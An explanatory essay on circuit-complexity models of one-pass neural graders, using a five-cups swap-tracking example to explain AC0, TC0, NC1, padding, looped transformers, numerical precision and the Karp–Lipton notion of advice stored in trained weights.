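# What a fixed-size neural network can check: circuit models of neural graders

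## Machines, circuits and certificates

A grader is a language model that reads a piece of work and returns a verdict or a score. The work might be a mathematical proof, a program, an exam answer or a log of another model's actions. People use the verdict to choose between answers, to reward a model in training or to decide whether an output is safe to act on. Many graders return it after a single run of the network. The network produces a score even when the input contains errors it cannot detect, so anyone relying on the score needs some independent idea of what the network can check.

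Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires, usually describes a checker as a computer program with a time limit. For neural networks, researchers have mostly used circuits instead, which are fixed arrangements of simple gates. The reason, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, is that today's language models, like circuits of fixed depth, work in parallel and through a fixed number of stages.

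### Five cups and a list of swaps

Five cups, A to E, stand in a row. The grader receives a list of n swaps, each of which exchanges the cups at two positions, and a claim about the final order of the cups. It must accept the claim if the order is right and reject it otherwise. For example, if the list is "positions 1 and 2, positions 2 and 5, positions 1 and 3", the row goes from ABCDE to BACDE, then BECDA, then CEBDA. The grader should therefore accept CEBDA and reject any other order, such as CEBAD.

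A person can do this by following the list with a finger, and a short program does it as reliably for a million swaps as for three. It is much less clear whether a network with a fixed number of layers can do it. Part of the check is easy. Every swap turns an even rearrangement into an odd one and vice versa, so after n swaps only 60 of the 120 possible orders can occur, and the length of the list alone determines which 60. A grader that tested only this, without tracking the cups, would reject about half of all randomly chosen wrong orders and score well above chance on a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong claims. The hard part is rejecting the 59 wrong orders that pass this test.

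### Polynomial time and certificates

The textbook model of feasible checking starts from the class P. A problem is in P if some program answers it in a number of steps that is at most a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or 5n³. The class NP contains the problems for which a program within that limit can check a "yes" if it gets some help. The help is a certificate, extra text that comes with the claim. Precisely, a problem is in NP if there are a polynomial-time verifier V and a polynomial p with two properties:

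- for every true claim x of length n, some certificate c of at most p(n) symbols makes V accept the pair (x, c);
- for every false claim x, no certificate makes V accept.

The second property covers every string a dishonest author could write, so nobody has to trust the certificate's author.

A standard example is 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, each of the form "at least one of these three holds", and the question is whether some assignment of values meets them all. The certificate is the assignment, and the verifier checks it against each condition once. Finding an assignment seems far harder. For lists of O(n) conditions, the fastest method cited in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) comes from OpenAI and takes 2^(O(n/√log n)) steps, which outgrows every polynomial. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have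 claimed results of this strength. The three complexity theorists interviewed in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* were helping to organise an independent review of the claims.

The P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most researchers suspect not, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), but nobody has a proof. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. These proofs do not settle P versus NP, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out.

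Checking a claim about the cups requires no certificate. A program can keep the current row in memory, update it n times and compare the result with the claim. The problem is therefore in P, and by the textbook standard that settles whether it can be checked efficiently. However, a neural grader that answers at once does not run that program.

### Inside one forward pass

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. The vectors then go through a fixed number of layers, L, in what is called a forward pass. In each layer, an operation called attention computes, for every position, a score for each position it may draw on, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the information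 at those positions. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, a grader turns the vector at one fixed position, typically the last, into a number between 0 and 1, and accepts if the number is at least one half.

A layer can count by averaging. Suppose each position in the list holds a 1 if its swap moves the cup at position 3, and a 0 otherwise. If the layer weights all positions equally, the average is the fraction of swaps that move that cup. Comparing this fraction with one half gives a majority vote over the list.

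An autoregressive model writes text one token at a time, appending each token to its input and running the forward pass again. This loop is the only source of extra sequential steps. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, observe that information travels at most L steps inside a pass, and that a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper. A grader that answers immediately therefore has the same L layers for three thousand swaps as for three.

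### Circuits and circuit families

A Boolean circuit takes n bits as input and outputs one bit. Wires lead from the inputs through gates to the output, without loops, and each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or some other simple function of the bits that reach it. A circuit's size is how many gates it has. Its depth is the largest number of gates a signal can pass through on the way from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence.

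Five cups have ten possible swaps and 120 possible orders, so four bits identify a swap and seven bits identify an order. A list of 100 swaps with a claimed order is a string of 407 bits, and a checker for such lists is a circuit with 407 inputs and one output.

A list of 101 swaps needs a different circuit because the number of inputs has changed. A general method for checking cups is therefore a circuit family, with one circuit for each input length. *Perfect diffusion is TC^0* (Liu, 2025) gives another reason to study families. Any single circuit is equivalent to a finite lookup table, so nothing about it is hard in principle. Difficulty appears only in how fast the circuits' size and depth must grow with n.

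Under this definition, the circuit for 407 bits may be unrelated to the circuit for 411. In a uniform family, one program (with tight limits of its own) can generate the circuit for any length. A nonuniform family doesn't need such a program. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues) considers questions whose only input is a string of n ones, so that there is a single yes-or-no answer for each n. A circuit with that answer built in has constant depth and at most about n gates. Such circuits exist even for the question "does computer program number n ever halt?", although no program could produce them all, because no algorithm can decide the question for all n.

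### The classes and an example for each

| Class | What it allows | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size; AND, OR and NOT gates, with any number of inputs to an AND or OR | Does any swap in the list move the cup at position 3? |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Do more than half of the swaps move the cup at position 3? |
| NC1 | Circuits of polynomial size and depth proportional to log n; at most two inputs per gate | Do these n swaps produce the claimed order? |
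| L | A program with about log n bits of working memory | On a map of two-way roads, can one drive from town s to town t? |
| P | A program with polynomially many steps | Can a given context-free grammar generate a given sentence? |
| NP | A polynomial-time verifier with a polynomial-size certificate | Can some assignment satisfy a given 3-SAT list? |
| P/poly | Circuits of polynomial size and any depth, uniform or not | Given n ones, does program number n halt? |

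A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. With constant inputs added, it can test whether at least k inputs are 1, for any chosen k, and two such tests show whether exactly k are. Constant depth is therefore enough to answer any question that depends only on how many inputs are 1. Sorting, multiplication and division of whole numbers are also in TC0.

Counting would also solve a simpler version of the cups problem, with two cups and a list whose entries are either "swap" or "leave". The cups end up reversed exactly when the number of swaps is odd, so the order of the entries doesn't matter. With five cups, the order does matter. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives a different row from making the same two swaps in reverse order, and nobody has found a way to replace tracking the cups with a fixed number of counting steps.

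A circuit can, however, do it in logarithmic depth. It combines the first swap with the second into one rearrangement, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time, then combines the results in pairs and repeats until one rearrangement is left. Each combination needs a small circuit of fixed size, since there are only 120 rearrangements. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty, so the number of rounds grows slowly, but no fixed number is enough for every n.

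Most complexity theorists believe that constant depth is impossible here. Tracking the cups is an instance of a word problem, in which one must find the product of a list of elements from a group (a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rearrangements of five cups). Strobl and colleagues report, based on a 1989 result by Barrington, that the version with five objects is complete for NC1, meaning that an AC0 circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into it. If TC0 circuits could solve this version, attaching them to the translation would give TC0 circuits for everything in NC1. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) explains that this works because an AC0 circuit followed by a TC0 circuit still has constant depth and polynomial size. Barrington's result concerns lists of arbitrary rearrangements, while the cups list contains only swaps, but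 this restriction does not make the problem easier. Any rearrangement of five cups can be made with at most four swaps, and a circuit that can count can rewrite the list as swaps in constant depth.

For uniform circuits, AC0 ⊆ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P. Researchers have proved little about which of these inclusions are strict.

- AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, because majority is not in AC0. At any constant depth, circuits without majority gates need more than polynomially many gates to compute it. The exact cost remained open until *Optimal Shallow Circuits for Majority* (2026) showed that an older bound had been right all along.
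- Whether TC0 is strictly smaller than NC1 is open, as *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) notes. So are the steps from NC1 to L and from L to P. Kolaitis and Sengupta add that nobody has even ruled out TC0 = P.
- P is strictly smaller than P/poly. Chukhin and colleagues recall that polynomial-size circuits can simulate every polynomial-time program with little overhead, which gives the inclusion, and the halting question on strings of ones is in P/poly and outside P.

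P also lies inside NP, and whether that inclusion is strict is the P versus NP problem. Any claim that one forward pass cannot check the cups at every length rests on the unproved assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ. The assumption is respectable, but it is supported more by long experience than by anything close to a proof. The best lower bound that Chukhin and colleagues cite for general circuits computing a function in P is about 3.5n gates.

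### Where the polynomial-time model misdescribes a trained network

The first error of the polynomial-time model is that it allows too many sequential steps. A program with a time limit of n² can take n² steps, each depending on the one before, while a forward pass has L layers regardless of n. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, TC0 circuits can compute anything a forward pass can. The cups problem is easy for a program that updates the row n times, but probably can't be solved by a network that must handle lists of every length with a fixed number of layers.

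The model is also too strict about what a checker may store in advance. A polynomial-time program is one finite text for all input lengths, and it must compute anything else it needs within its time limit. The program may contain a table, but the table cannot grow with n unless the program has time to fill it in. A neural network's weights, however, hold the results of training, which happens beforehand and can use vastly more computation than any later forward pass. Circuits can also hold content computed beforehand. The circuit for length n can contain polynomially many bits of it, however long they took to find. Complexity theorists use the term "advice" for such content when it depends only on the length of the input.

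As a model of a one-pass grader, P is too generous about depth and too strict about stored content. The halting question on strings of ones is in nonuniform TC0 but outside P. If TC0 and NC1 differ even for nonuniform circuits, the cups problem is in P but outside nonuniform TC0, so neither class contains the other. A proof that a check has a polynomial-time verifier therefore doesn't guarantee that a one-pass grader can perform it, and a proof that no polynomial-time program can perform a check doesn't rule out a family of networks with the right content in their weights. P/poly corrects only the second error, because it allows stored content but still allows any depth. Nonuniform TC0 corrects both, at least for a family of networks whose weights may change with the input length.

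The choice of model also affects what to ask an author to submit. A polynomial-time verifier needs no certificate for the cups, because it can work out the final order alone. But a grader with a fixed number of layers may be unable to check the claim without extra text describing what happened between the first swap and the last.

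## Modelling one forward pass as a constant-depth circuit

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that TC0 circuits can compute whatever a transformer with ordinary attention computes in one forward pass, by building each part of the network from gates. The proof's main assumption is log precision, meaning that on an input of n tokens, every number in the network, including intermediate results, has at most c log n bits for some constant c. With fewer bits, a network that keeps a fixed number of values per token could not represent a token's position in a long input. A single number with unlimited bits could hold the whole input, and earlier papers used assumptions of this kind to prove that transformers can simulate any program.

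### From layers to gates

Most of the proof uses lookup tables. Any function of k input bits has a table with 2^k rows, which a circuit of depth 3 can read. NOT gates invert the inputs, an AND gate for each row outputs 1 when the input matches that row, and an OR gate for each output bit combines the AND gates for the rows where that bit is 1. The table is usually too large to be practical, but if k = c log₂ n for a constant c, it has n^c rows, which is polynomial in n. In this model a token's whole vector takes O(log n) bits, so every operation on one or two tokens has a table of polynomial size.

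In the cups example, each swap is one token and the claimed order is one more token. The circuit works as follows, where s is the depth of a circuit that adds n numbers.

1. For every token, a table turns the token and its position into a starting vector (depth 3).
2. For every pair of positions, a table turns the two vectors into an attention score (depth 3). All pairs go through at the same time.
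3. For every position, an addition circuit totals the scores (depth s).
4. For every pair, a table divides the score by the total and multiplies the vector by the result (depth 3).
5. For every position, an addition circuit sums these weighted vectors (depth s).
6. For every position, a table does the work of the small feed-forward network (depth 3).

Steps 2 to 6 make up one layer and have depth 9 + 2s, so a network with L layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)L. If s is constant, so is the total depth. The circuit for a list of a million swaps has far more gates than the circuit for a list of a thousand, but it is no deeper. The argument covers a grader that outputs a score or a single token, but not one that reads back its own output before it decides.

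The additions are the only steps that need majority gates, because they combine information from all n positions at once. A textbook construction adds the n numbers in constant depth. It cuts each number into blocks of log n bits. Within a block, it feeds a bit worth 2^k into the counting gates 2^k times, which is never more than n, so that counting the ones gives the block's total over all n numbers. This total is below n², so it fits in two blocks' worth of bits and extends only into the next block. The totals of the even-numbered blocks therefore fit side by side into one long number, and those of the odd-numbered blocks into another. A constant-depth circuit can add these two numbers without majority gates.

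This method works for whole numbers, but networks compute with floating-point numbers, which have the form m · 2^e. Merrill and Sabharwal scale these up to whole numbers, add them exactly and round once at the end. If the exponent has O(log n) bits, the length of the scaled numbers in bits is polynomial in n.

The tables serve only to prove a bound. They would be too large to build, since a vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers would need a table with 2^64,000 rows. For networks whose width grows with n, the proofs use arithmetic circuits instead, since multiplication and division are also in TC0. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to prove the same bound for any width up to a polynomial in n.

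### One network, one program for all the circuits

The circuits for different n all come from the same network, so they should resemble each other, and several papers make this precise. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a program with O(log n) bits of memory can print the circuit for length n. The program only has to track the layer, the position and its place in the current table. Strobl (2023), in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits*, proved the same for transformers with a simplified kind of attention, which an earlier proof had placed only in nonuniform TC0.

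A stricter requirement, DLOGTIME uniformity, is that a program can determine any single detail of the wiring, such as whether gate 17 feeds gate 40, in time proportional to log n. Merrill and Sabharwal later met this requirement too, as Strobl and colleagues report. This required the parts of the network to be uniform as well, and *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) contains proofs of this for the embedding, the attention mechanism, the feed-forward block and the output.

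*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) then removed most of the dependence on precision. The bound still holds if the numbers have polynomially many bits, and for averaging hard attention (explained below) it holds with no limit on precision. A grader therefore stays in TC0 whether it computes with 16-bit, 64-bit or million-bit numbers.

The uniform bound also describes a single network with fixed weights more accurately, because it excludes the unary halting problem (the halting problem with inputs encoded as strings of ones), which nonuniform TC0 contains.

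### What changes with precision and attention

Going below log n bits does make a difference. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a constant-depth forward pass with a constant number of bits per number computes only functions in AC0, even if the vectors have polynomially many entries.

Their proof also addresses a weakness in the earlier proofs. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the numbers are added exactly and rounded once at the end, but hardware rounds after each addition of two numbers, so the order of the additions can change the result. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048 because the format can't represent 2,049. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice therefore gives 2,048, while adding 1 + 1 first gives 2,050. The block construction depends on regrouping the numbers freely,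 so it doesn't work when every addition is rounded.

Li and colleagues treat the running total as the state of a small machine that reads the numbers one by one. The total has a constant number of bits, so the machine has a constant number of states. Rounded addition also preserves order: adding the same number to two totals and rounding never makes the larger one smaller than the other. So if a sequence of numbers raises the total from x to y, applying it again to y gives at least y, and repeating it never brings the total back to x. The same holds for a sequence that lowers the total. A machine is called "counter-free" if repeating a sequence can never make it cycle through different states, and by a classical theorem AC0 circuits can simulate every such machine.

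To track whether the number of ones is odd, a running total would have to alternate between two states, but rounding rules out that cycle. The argument requires numbers that overflow to stick at the largest value the format can hold. If they wrapped round to the smallest value instead, the total could cycle. London and Kanade (2025) note in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that AC0 is then no longer an upper bound.

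At constant precision, a grader can still check whether any swap in a list of any length moves the cup at position 3. On long enough lists, it cannot tell whether more than half of the swaps do, or solve the two-cup version with "swap" and "leave" entries. It can apply the parity test to the claimed order, because the encoding of the last position can give it the length of the list.

For log precision with rounding at every step, Li and colleagues recover the TC0 bound, but only for fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent. Whether the bound holds with even a constant number of exponent bits is open. They also assume that the machine adds the numbers one after another, and leave tree-shaped addition for later work.

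The type of attention matters less than precision, except in the case of unique hard attention. Softmax attention, the kind used in actual language models, gives some weight to every position. Theorists also study two simplified versions. In averaging hard attention, a position takes the average over all positions that share the highest score. In unique hard attention, it takes the content of a single position. This requires no addition, so AND, OR and NOT gates are enough at any precision, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list AC0 as the upper bound. This bound is not tight, since such networks cannot solve some AC0 problems.

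The table shows what one forward pass of constant depth can compute if the input contains only the submission itself.

| Attention | Bits per number | Width of the vectors | Problems solved in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Any | Fixed | Part of AC0 |
| Averaging hard or softmax | Constant | Fixed | A small part of AC0 |
| Softmax | Constant | Proportional to log n | Part of AC0 |
| Softmax | Constant | Polynomial in n | Exactly AC0 |
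| Averaging hard or softmax | Proportional to log n | Fixed | Inside TC0; nobody knows whether it is all of TC0 |
| Softmax | Proportional to log n | Polynomial in n | Exactly TC0 |

Li and colleagues proved the two exact results, which allow a different network for each input length. These results have limited practical use because a real grader's vectors don't get longer when the submission does.

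### Blank tokens

A network of modest width may be unable to compute everything in TC0. Attention compares every pair of positions, which takes about n² comparisons per layer for an input of n tokens, while a TC0 circuit can have n³ or even n¹⁰ gates. Lengthening the input with tokens that carry no information is one way to allow more comparisons.

London and Kanade recount the early experiments with filler tokens, which came before any theory of them. Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's written reasoning with dots at test time and found that the model did worse. Goyal and colleagues trained a model from the start with up to 50 "pause tokens" before its answer, and it did better on common-sense questions and school mathematics. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman found a similar gain on simple mathematical tasks, but only when training included explicit labels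 for intermediate results that the network could compute in parallel. They knew that filler tokens could not take a transformer beyond TC0, but left open whether fillers let it solve everything in TC0, or even everything in AC0.

London and Kanade showed that, for transformers whose vectors grow in proportion to log n and which are given polynomially many blank tokens, constant precision yields exactly AC0 and log precision exactly TC0. In their construction, each blank token represents one gate or wire of the circuit. The position encodings contain the wiring, which determines where each token attends. Two transformer layers simulate each layer of the circuit. The first copies the values of finished gates to the tokens for their outgoing wires. The second sums the values on the wires entering each new gate, and its feed-forward part compares the sum with the gate's threshold.

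Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, reached TC0 by another route, for a single network that handles all input lengths. They describe the problem as a logical formula about positions in the input, and let each blank token stand for one way of filling in the formula's variables. For example, a formula that tests whether more than half of all pairs of entries in the list name the same swap has two variables, the positions i and j. For a list of 100 swaps, 10,000 blank tokens cover all pairs. Each token fetches entries i and j and compares them, and then an attention layer averages the results. A formula with three variables would need a million tokens.

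The blanks add width because the network processes all of them at once. Every blank is present before the pass begins and goes through the same L layers as the swaps. The extra positions can hold more intermediate results side by side, but a result that depends on another must still be computed in a later layer. In written reasoning, by contrast, each new token can depend on the result of a complete earlier pass. London and Kanade also prove that, at constant precision, blanks can't replace layers, because for any number of layers there is a larger number that solves more problems, even if both networks receive polynomially many blanks. A row of dots after the list of swaps therefore does not let a grader track the five cups for lists of every length, unless TC0 equals NC1.

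How much the blanks add depends on precision. London and Kanade prove that at constant precision and width proportional to log n, blanks strictly increase what nonuniform networks can compute. Without blanks, circuits of size n^k, for some fixed k, can simulate the network, and AC0 contains problems that need larger circuits. At log precision they can't prove any gain, because the known lower bounds for threshold circuits are too weak. Svete and colleagues conjecture that a network of realistic size without blanks can't solve some problems in TC0.

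With blanks, most of the distinctions in the table disappear. Svete and colleagues show that softmax and averaging hard attention then have the same power. Width doesn't matter either, provided that width times precision is at least proportional to log n, the minimum needed to tell n positions apart. Constant precision gives AC0 and growing precision gives TC0, but precision beyond log n bits adds nothing. The remaining factor is depth. This robustness makes it more plausible that the two classes describe real networks and are not artefacts of one model.

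Training does not necessarily find these solutions. London and Kanade trained small transformers, with two layers and four attention heads, to decide whether a string of 20 to 300 bits contains an odd number of ones. Trained on the final answer alone, none did better than chance at any length, with or without pause tokens. They then added labels for intermediate results. Without pause tokens, a network in which each token could attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models, fell to chance by 100 bits. Removing that restriction kept accuracy nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, and a restricted network with n pause tokens did better still. The comparison is imperfect because the restricted network without pauses had to learn from different labels, the running parities, since no token before the last can attend to the whole string. Each result is also an average over only three training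 runs. Given these difficulties in training, appending dots to the prompt of a grader that never trained with them is unlikely to achieve much.

### Loops and state-space models

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before producing an output. If the number of repetitions is fixed, say at eight, the network is deeper but still has constant depth, so everything above applies. Looping changes the circuit class only if the number of repetitions grows with the submission's length.

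Repeating its block only about log n times gives a network enough depth to track the cups by combining the swaps in pairs, as the NC1 circuit does. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that a log-precision transformer with blank tokens and on the order of (log n)^d repetitions computes exactly TC^d, which is defined like TC0 except that the depth may grow as (log n)^d. For d = 1, this class includes all of NC1, and therefore the cups problem, as well as the problem of deciding whether a road map connects two towns. Svete and colleagues show that constant precision gives the corresponding class without majority gates, AC^d, which also contains NC1 when d = 1. A looped network can therefore track the cups even at constant precision, but blank tokens can't make up for missing loops. Using separate layers instead of a repeated block would give the same power, but the network itself would have to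 grow with the input.

State-space models, an alternative to transformers, read the input from left to right and update a fixed-size summary, called the state, at every token. This seems well suited to following cups, but designers usually keep the update simple enough for hardware to compute all the states in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal argued in 2023 that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They called the idea speculative, and it is not a theorem about state-space models.

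Suppose, as in the simplest designs, that the update multiplies each entry of the state by some number and then adds a contribution from the new token. After n tokens, each entry is a sum of at most n + 1 terms, and each term is a product of numbers. TC0 circuits can compute long products and long sums, so if we ignore rounding at each step, the whole layer stays in TC0 however many tokens it processes.

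The argument fails if each token can multiply the state by a full matrix of its own. Each swap of two cups is a five-by-five matrix of zeros and ones, and the product of n of these matrices gives the final order. Merrill and Sabharwal list long matrix products among the problems outside TC0 under the usual conjectures. A model with this kind of update could track the cups exactly, using either n sequential steps or about log n rounds of pairwise multiplication. The argument also fails for older recurrent networks, which apply a nonlinear function to the state at every step. Whether it holds for a grader that isn't a transformer therefore depends on how the state changes from one token to the next, which can't be determined from the architecture's name alone.

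### Which class to assume for a real grader

Taken literally, the constant-precision theorem seems to fit real graders best, because their numbers have 16 or 32 bits whatever the length of the submission. That would put them in AC0, but the theorem only matters once the input is long compared with what those bits can hold, and a grader may never receive an input that long. A running total of ones stops growing at 256 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, at 2,048 in the standard 16-bit format, and at about 16.8 million with 32 bits. The 32-bit limit is far above the 256,000 tokens that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example of a context window. Up to such a limit, a network with a fixed number of bits can count as if it had log precision.

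TC0 is the safer assumption when deciding that a grader cannot do a check. This bound holds for softmax attention, for any precision and width up to a polynomial, and with or without blank tokens, so most of the details a buyer doesn't know about the model won't change the conclusion. If a check appears to lie outside TC0, a wider network with more precise arithmetic still won't be able to do it at every input length. Assuming AC0 would also rule out checks that ordinary hardware can handle, such as majority votes over a few hundred items.

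Membership in TC0 is much weaker evidence that a grader can do a check. The exact results need blank tokens or very wide vectors, and they apply to weights constructed by hand. Compression can also take away the ability to count. Many providers store weights with fewer bits to save memory. According to Svete and colleagues, and also to London and Kanade, this need not reduce what the model can compute in principle, as long as the values computed during the pass keep their precision. London and Kanade also require that the feed-forward part can still compare numbers exactly. If the values computed during the pass also drop to a few bits, the AC0 bound starts to matter at realistic lengths.

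The choice between AC0 and TC0 hardly matters for tracking the five cups, which is outside AC0 and probably outside TC0 as well. It does matter for a grader that must check whether more than half of the swaps move the cup at position 3, because that check is in TC0 but not in AC0. So before relying on such a grader's verdict, one should find out which number format the hardware uses for addition and test the grader on the longest lists it will have to handle.

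## Accounting for what the trained weights store

A forward pass has few sequential steps, but it uses weights that took far more computation to find. In *Some Connections between Nonuniform and Uniform Complexity Classes*, Karp and Lipton (1980) introduced a way to account for such stored content, which they called advice.

### One string for each input length

Advice is a sequence of strings α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on, one for each input length. A program solves a problem with a(n) bits of advice if, for every n, αₙ has a(n) bits and the program answers correctly on every input x of length n when given the pair (x, αₙ). P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-time programs can solve with polynomially many bits of advice.

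In the cups example, one bit of advice could record whether n swaps produce an even or an odd rearrangement. Unlike a certificate, this bit is the same for every claim of a given length, and the definition assumes it is correct.

Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, prove that polynomial-time programs with polynomial advice decide the same languages as polynomial-size circuits. A program can simulate a circuit for inputs of length n if its advice is a description of that circuit. Conversely, a polynomial-time program running on inputs of length n can be converted into a circuit with two sets of inputs, one for x and one for the advice. Fixing the advice inputs to αₙ leaves a circuit for x alone.

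The equivalence also holds at constant depth. Suppose the advice has one bit for every possible wire between two gates. A uniform circuit can then combine each gate's output with the bit for each wire leaving it, so only the wires in the description carry a signal. Nonuniform TC0 is therefore uniform TC0 with polynomial advice, and adding advice to the model of a one-pass grader does not make it deeper.

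The definition does not require the advice to be computable, so one bit per input length is enough to decide the halting problem on strings of ones. For a problem with no exploitable structure, the advice would have to store an answer for each of the 2ⁿ inputs of length n, and polynomial-length advice is too short for that.

### Random bits as advice

An argument by the computer scientist Leonard Adleman shows that advice can replace random bits. Suppose a checker uses random bits and gives the right verdict with probability at least 2/3 on every input. If it runs 13n times with fresh random bits each time, the majority verdict is wrong with probability below 2⁻ⁿ. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value.

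So for any one input, fewer than one in 2ⁿ of the possible random strings lead to a wrong majority. There are 2ⁿ inputs of length n, so the strings that fail on at least one input are fewer than the total number of strings. At least one string therefore leads to the right verdict on every input, and it can serve as αₙ. For a list of 100 swaps with a claimed order, which takes 407 bits, αₙ would contain the random bits for 5,291 runs.

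Liu uses this argument for constant-depth networks. The runs can happen in parallel and majority gates can take the vote, so the depth grows only by a constant. The same reasoning applies to the common practice of sampling several verdicts from a grader and taking the majority. If each verdict comes from one forward pass and is right with probability at least 2/3 on every input, majority voting can solve only problems in nonuniform TC0, however many verdicts it combines.

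### When trained weights count as advice

A grader that uses the same frozen weights for submissions of every length n has one finite string of weights, which a program can include in its text. The same program then works for every n, so it needs no advice. A trillion bits of weights would make the program long, but its length would still be constant.

Svete and colleagues call such a model fully uniform, and they also require its position encodings to follow a single scheme. Their looser definition lets a program with about log n bits of memory construct a separate network for each input length n. The position encodings may then depend on the input length, and so may the softmax temperature, which controls how sharply attention concentrates on the highest scores. Information that depends on length could therefore reach a network without going through its weight matrices. They suspect that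 softmax attention needs some of this freedom to imitate averaging hard attention, because the temperature has to change as the input grows.

An argument that a single network cannot perform a check can rest on the weaker assumption that uniform TC0 is smaller than uniform NC1. Researchers have also proved stronger lower bounds for uniform circuits. But the conclusion would only be that the grader fails at some lengths. It could still be right on every submission up to some length, even if the problem is undecidable.

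Developers also train larger networks for longer inputs. If nothing restricts how they find the weights, the sequence of networks is a nonuniform family. Ruling out a check then requires the stronger assumption that no nonuniform TC0 family can perform it, but the conclusion covers every training method, including future ones. Positive results are less useful under this reading. Li and colleagues, for example, prove that suitable weights exist for each length but do not provide a practical way to find them.

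However, training is itself a computation, so it cannot produce arbitrary advice. Suppose that training a network for length n, including generating and labelling the examples, takes polynomially many steps. A single program could then train the network and run it on the submission in polynomial time. Everything the sequence of networks can check is therefore in P, so the networks cannot answer the halting question. The stored weights may still help a constant-depth network, since training is not limited to constant depth.

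*Complexity-Restricted Advice Functions* (Köbler and Thierauf, 1991) studies advice whose computational complexity is limited in this way. In one case, the advice encodes the best solution to an optimisation problem whose candidates can be scored in polynomial time. This resembles an ideal form of training that always finds the weights with the fewest errors on a given set of examples. A polynomial-time program with such advice can solve only problems in P^NP, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with access to correct answers to NP questions. So if a polynomial-time program generates the examples, even a perfect optimiser would not put undecidable content into the weights.

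Two things loosen these bounds. First, labels may come from people, experiments or very long searches, and a polynomial-time program might be unable to reproduce them. Second, training draws random numbers, which can easily supply the strings in Adleman's argument. With 26n runs instead of 13n, all but a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the random strings give the right answer on every input, so a developer could pick one at random and almost certainly succeed.

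The right reading depends on the question. For someone buying one frozen model, the model is a single program, and the same reading applies to a rubric in its prompt if the text is identical for every submission. A developer's promise that the next, larger model will handle longer submissions is a claim about a sequence of networks with feasible training. The unrestricted reading is most useful for showing that no choice of weights would help. It is also the safest for a negative conclusion, because a check outside nonuniform TC0 is impossible under the other two readings as well.

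### How much 70 billion weights can hold

A network with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each stores 1.12 trillion bits. A table with a one-bit verdict for every 40-bit input, the length of five characters of plain text, needs 2⁴⁰ bits, or about 1.10 trillion. It would just fit if the network could use every bit for the table. A table for 41-bit inputs needs 2.20 trillion bits and would not fit.

A cleverer encoding can't avoid this limit when the verdicts are arbitrary. With the architecture fixed, the weights can take at most 2^(1.12 trillion) settings, but there are 2^(2.20 trillion) ways to assign verdicts to the 41-bit inputs. The network therefore can't implement nearly all of them, however it is trained. Arora and Barak prove a similar result for circuits: for n of at least 100, almost all functions of n bits need at least 2ⁿ/(10n) gates. A grader can handle longer inputs only by exploiting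 some regularity in the check.

The cups have 10 swaps and 120 orders of 7 bits each, with enough regularity that there is a choice of what to store in the weights.

| Stored table | Bits | Longest list within 1.12 trillion bits | Look-ups in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict for each list and claimed order | 120 × 10ⁿ | 9 swaps | 1 |
| The final order for each list | 7 × 10ⁿ | 11 swaps | 1 |
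| The combined effect of any four rearrangements | 1.45 billion | Any | About log₄ n |
| The combined effect of any two rearrangements | 100,800 | Any | About log₂ n |
| The new order after each swap from each order | 8,400 | Any | n |

The smallest table works for a list of any length, but the grader must consult it n times in sequence. A table that gives the answer in one step becomes too large to store at 11 swaps. Between these sizes, larger tables can reduce the depth, but they need far more storage. Going from pairs to groups of four takes 14,400 times as many bits and only halves the number of rounds, from 20 to 10 for a million swaps.

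Advice that grows with n improves the rate a little. With a table of polynomial size, each round can combine on the order of log n rearrangements, so about log n / log log n rounds are enough. The number of rounds still grows without limit. A grader with ten times as many weights but the same number of layers could tabulate only one more swap.

### Stored content in place of a certificate

A certificate for 3-SAT is an assignment of values to the variables. A circuit can check it in constant depth because it can look up the three values in every condition at once. Without the assignment, the grader would have to decide whether a satisfying one exists. Polynomial-size circuits of unrestricted depth might conceivably do this with the right stored content, and the Karp–Lipton theorem is the main reason to doubt it.

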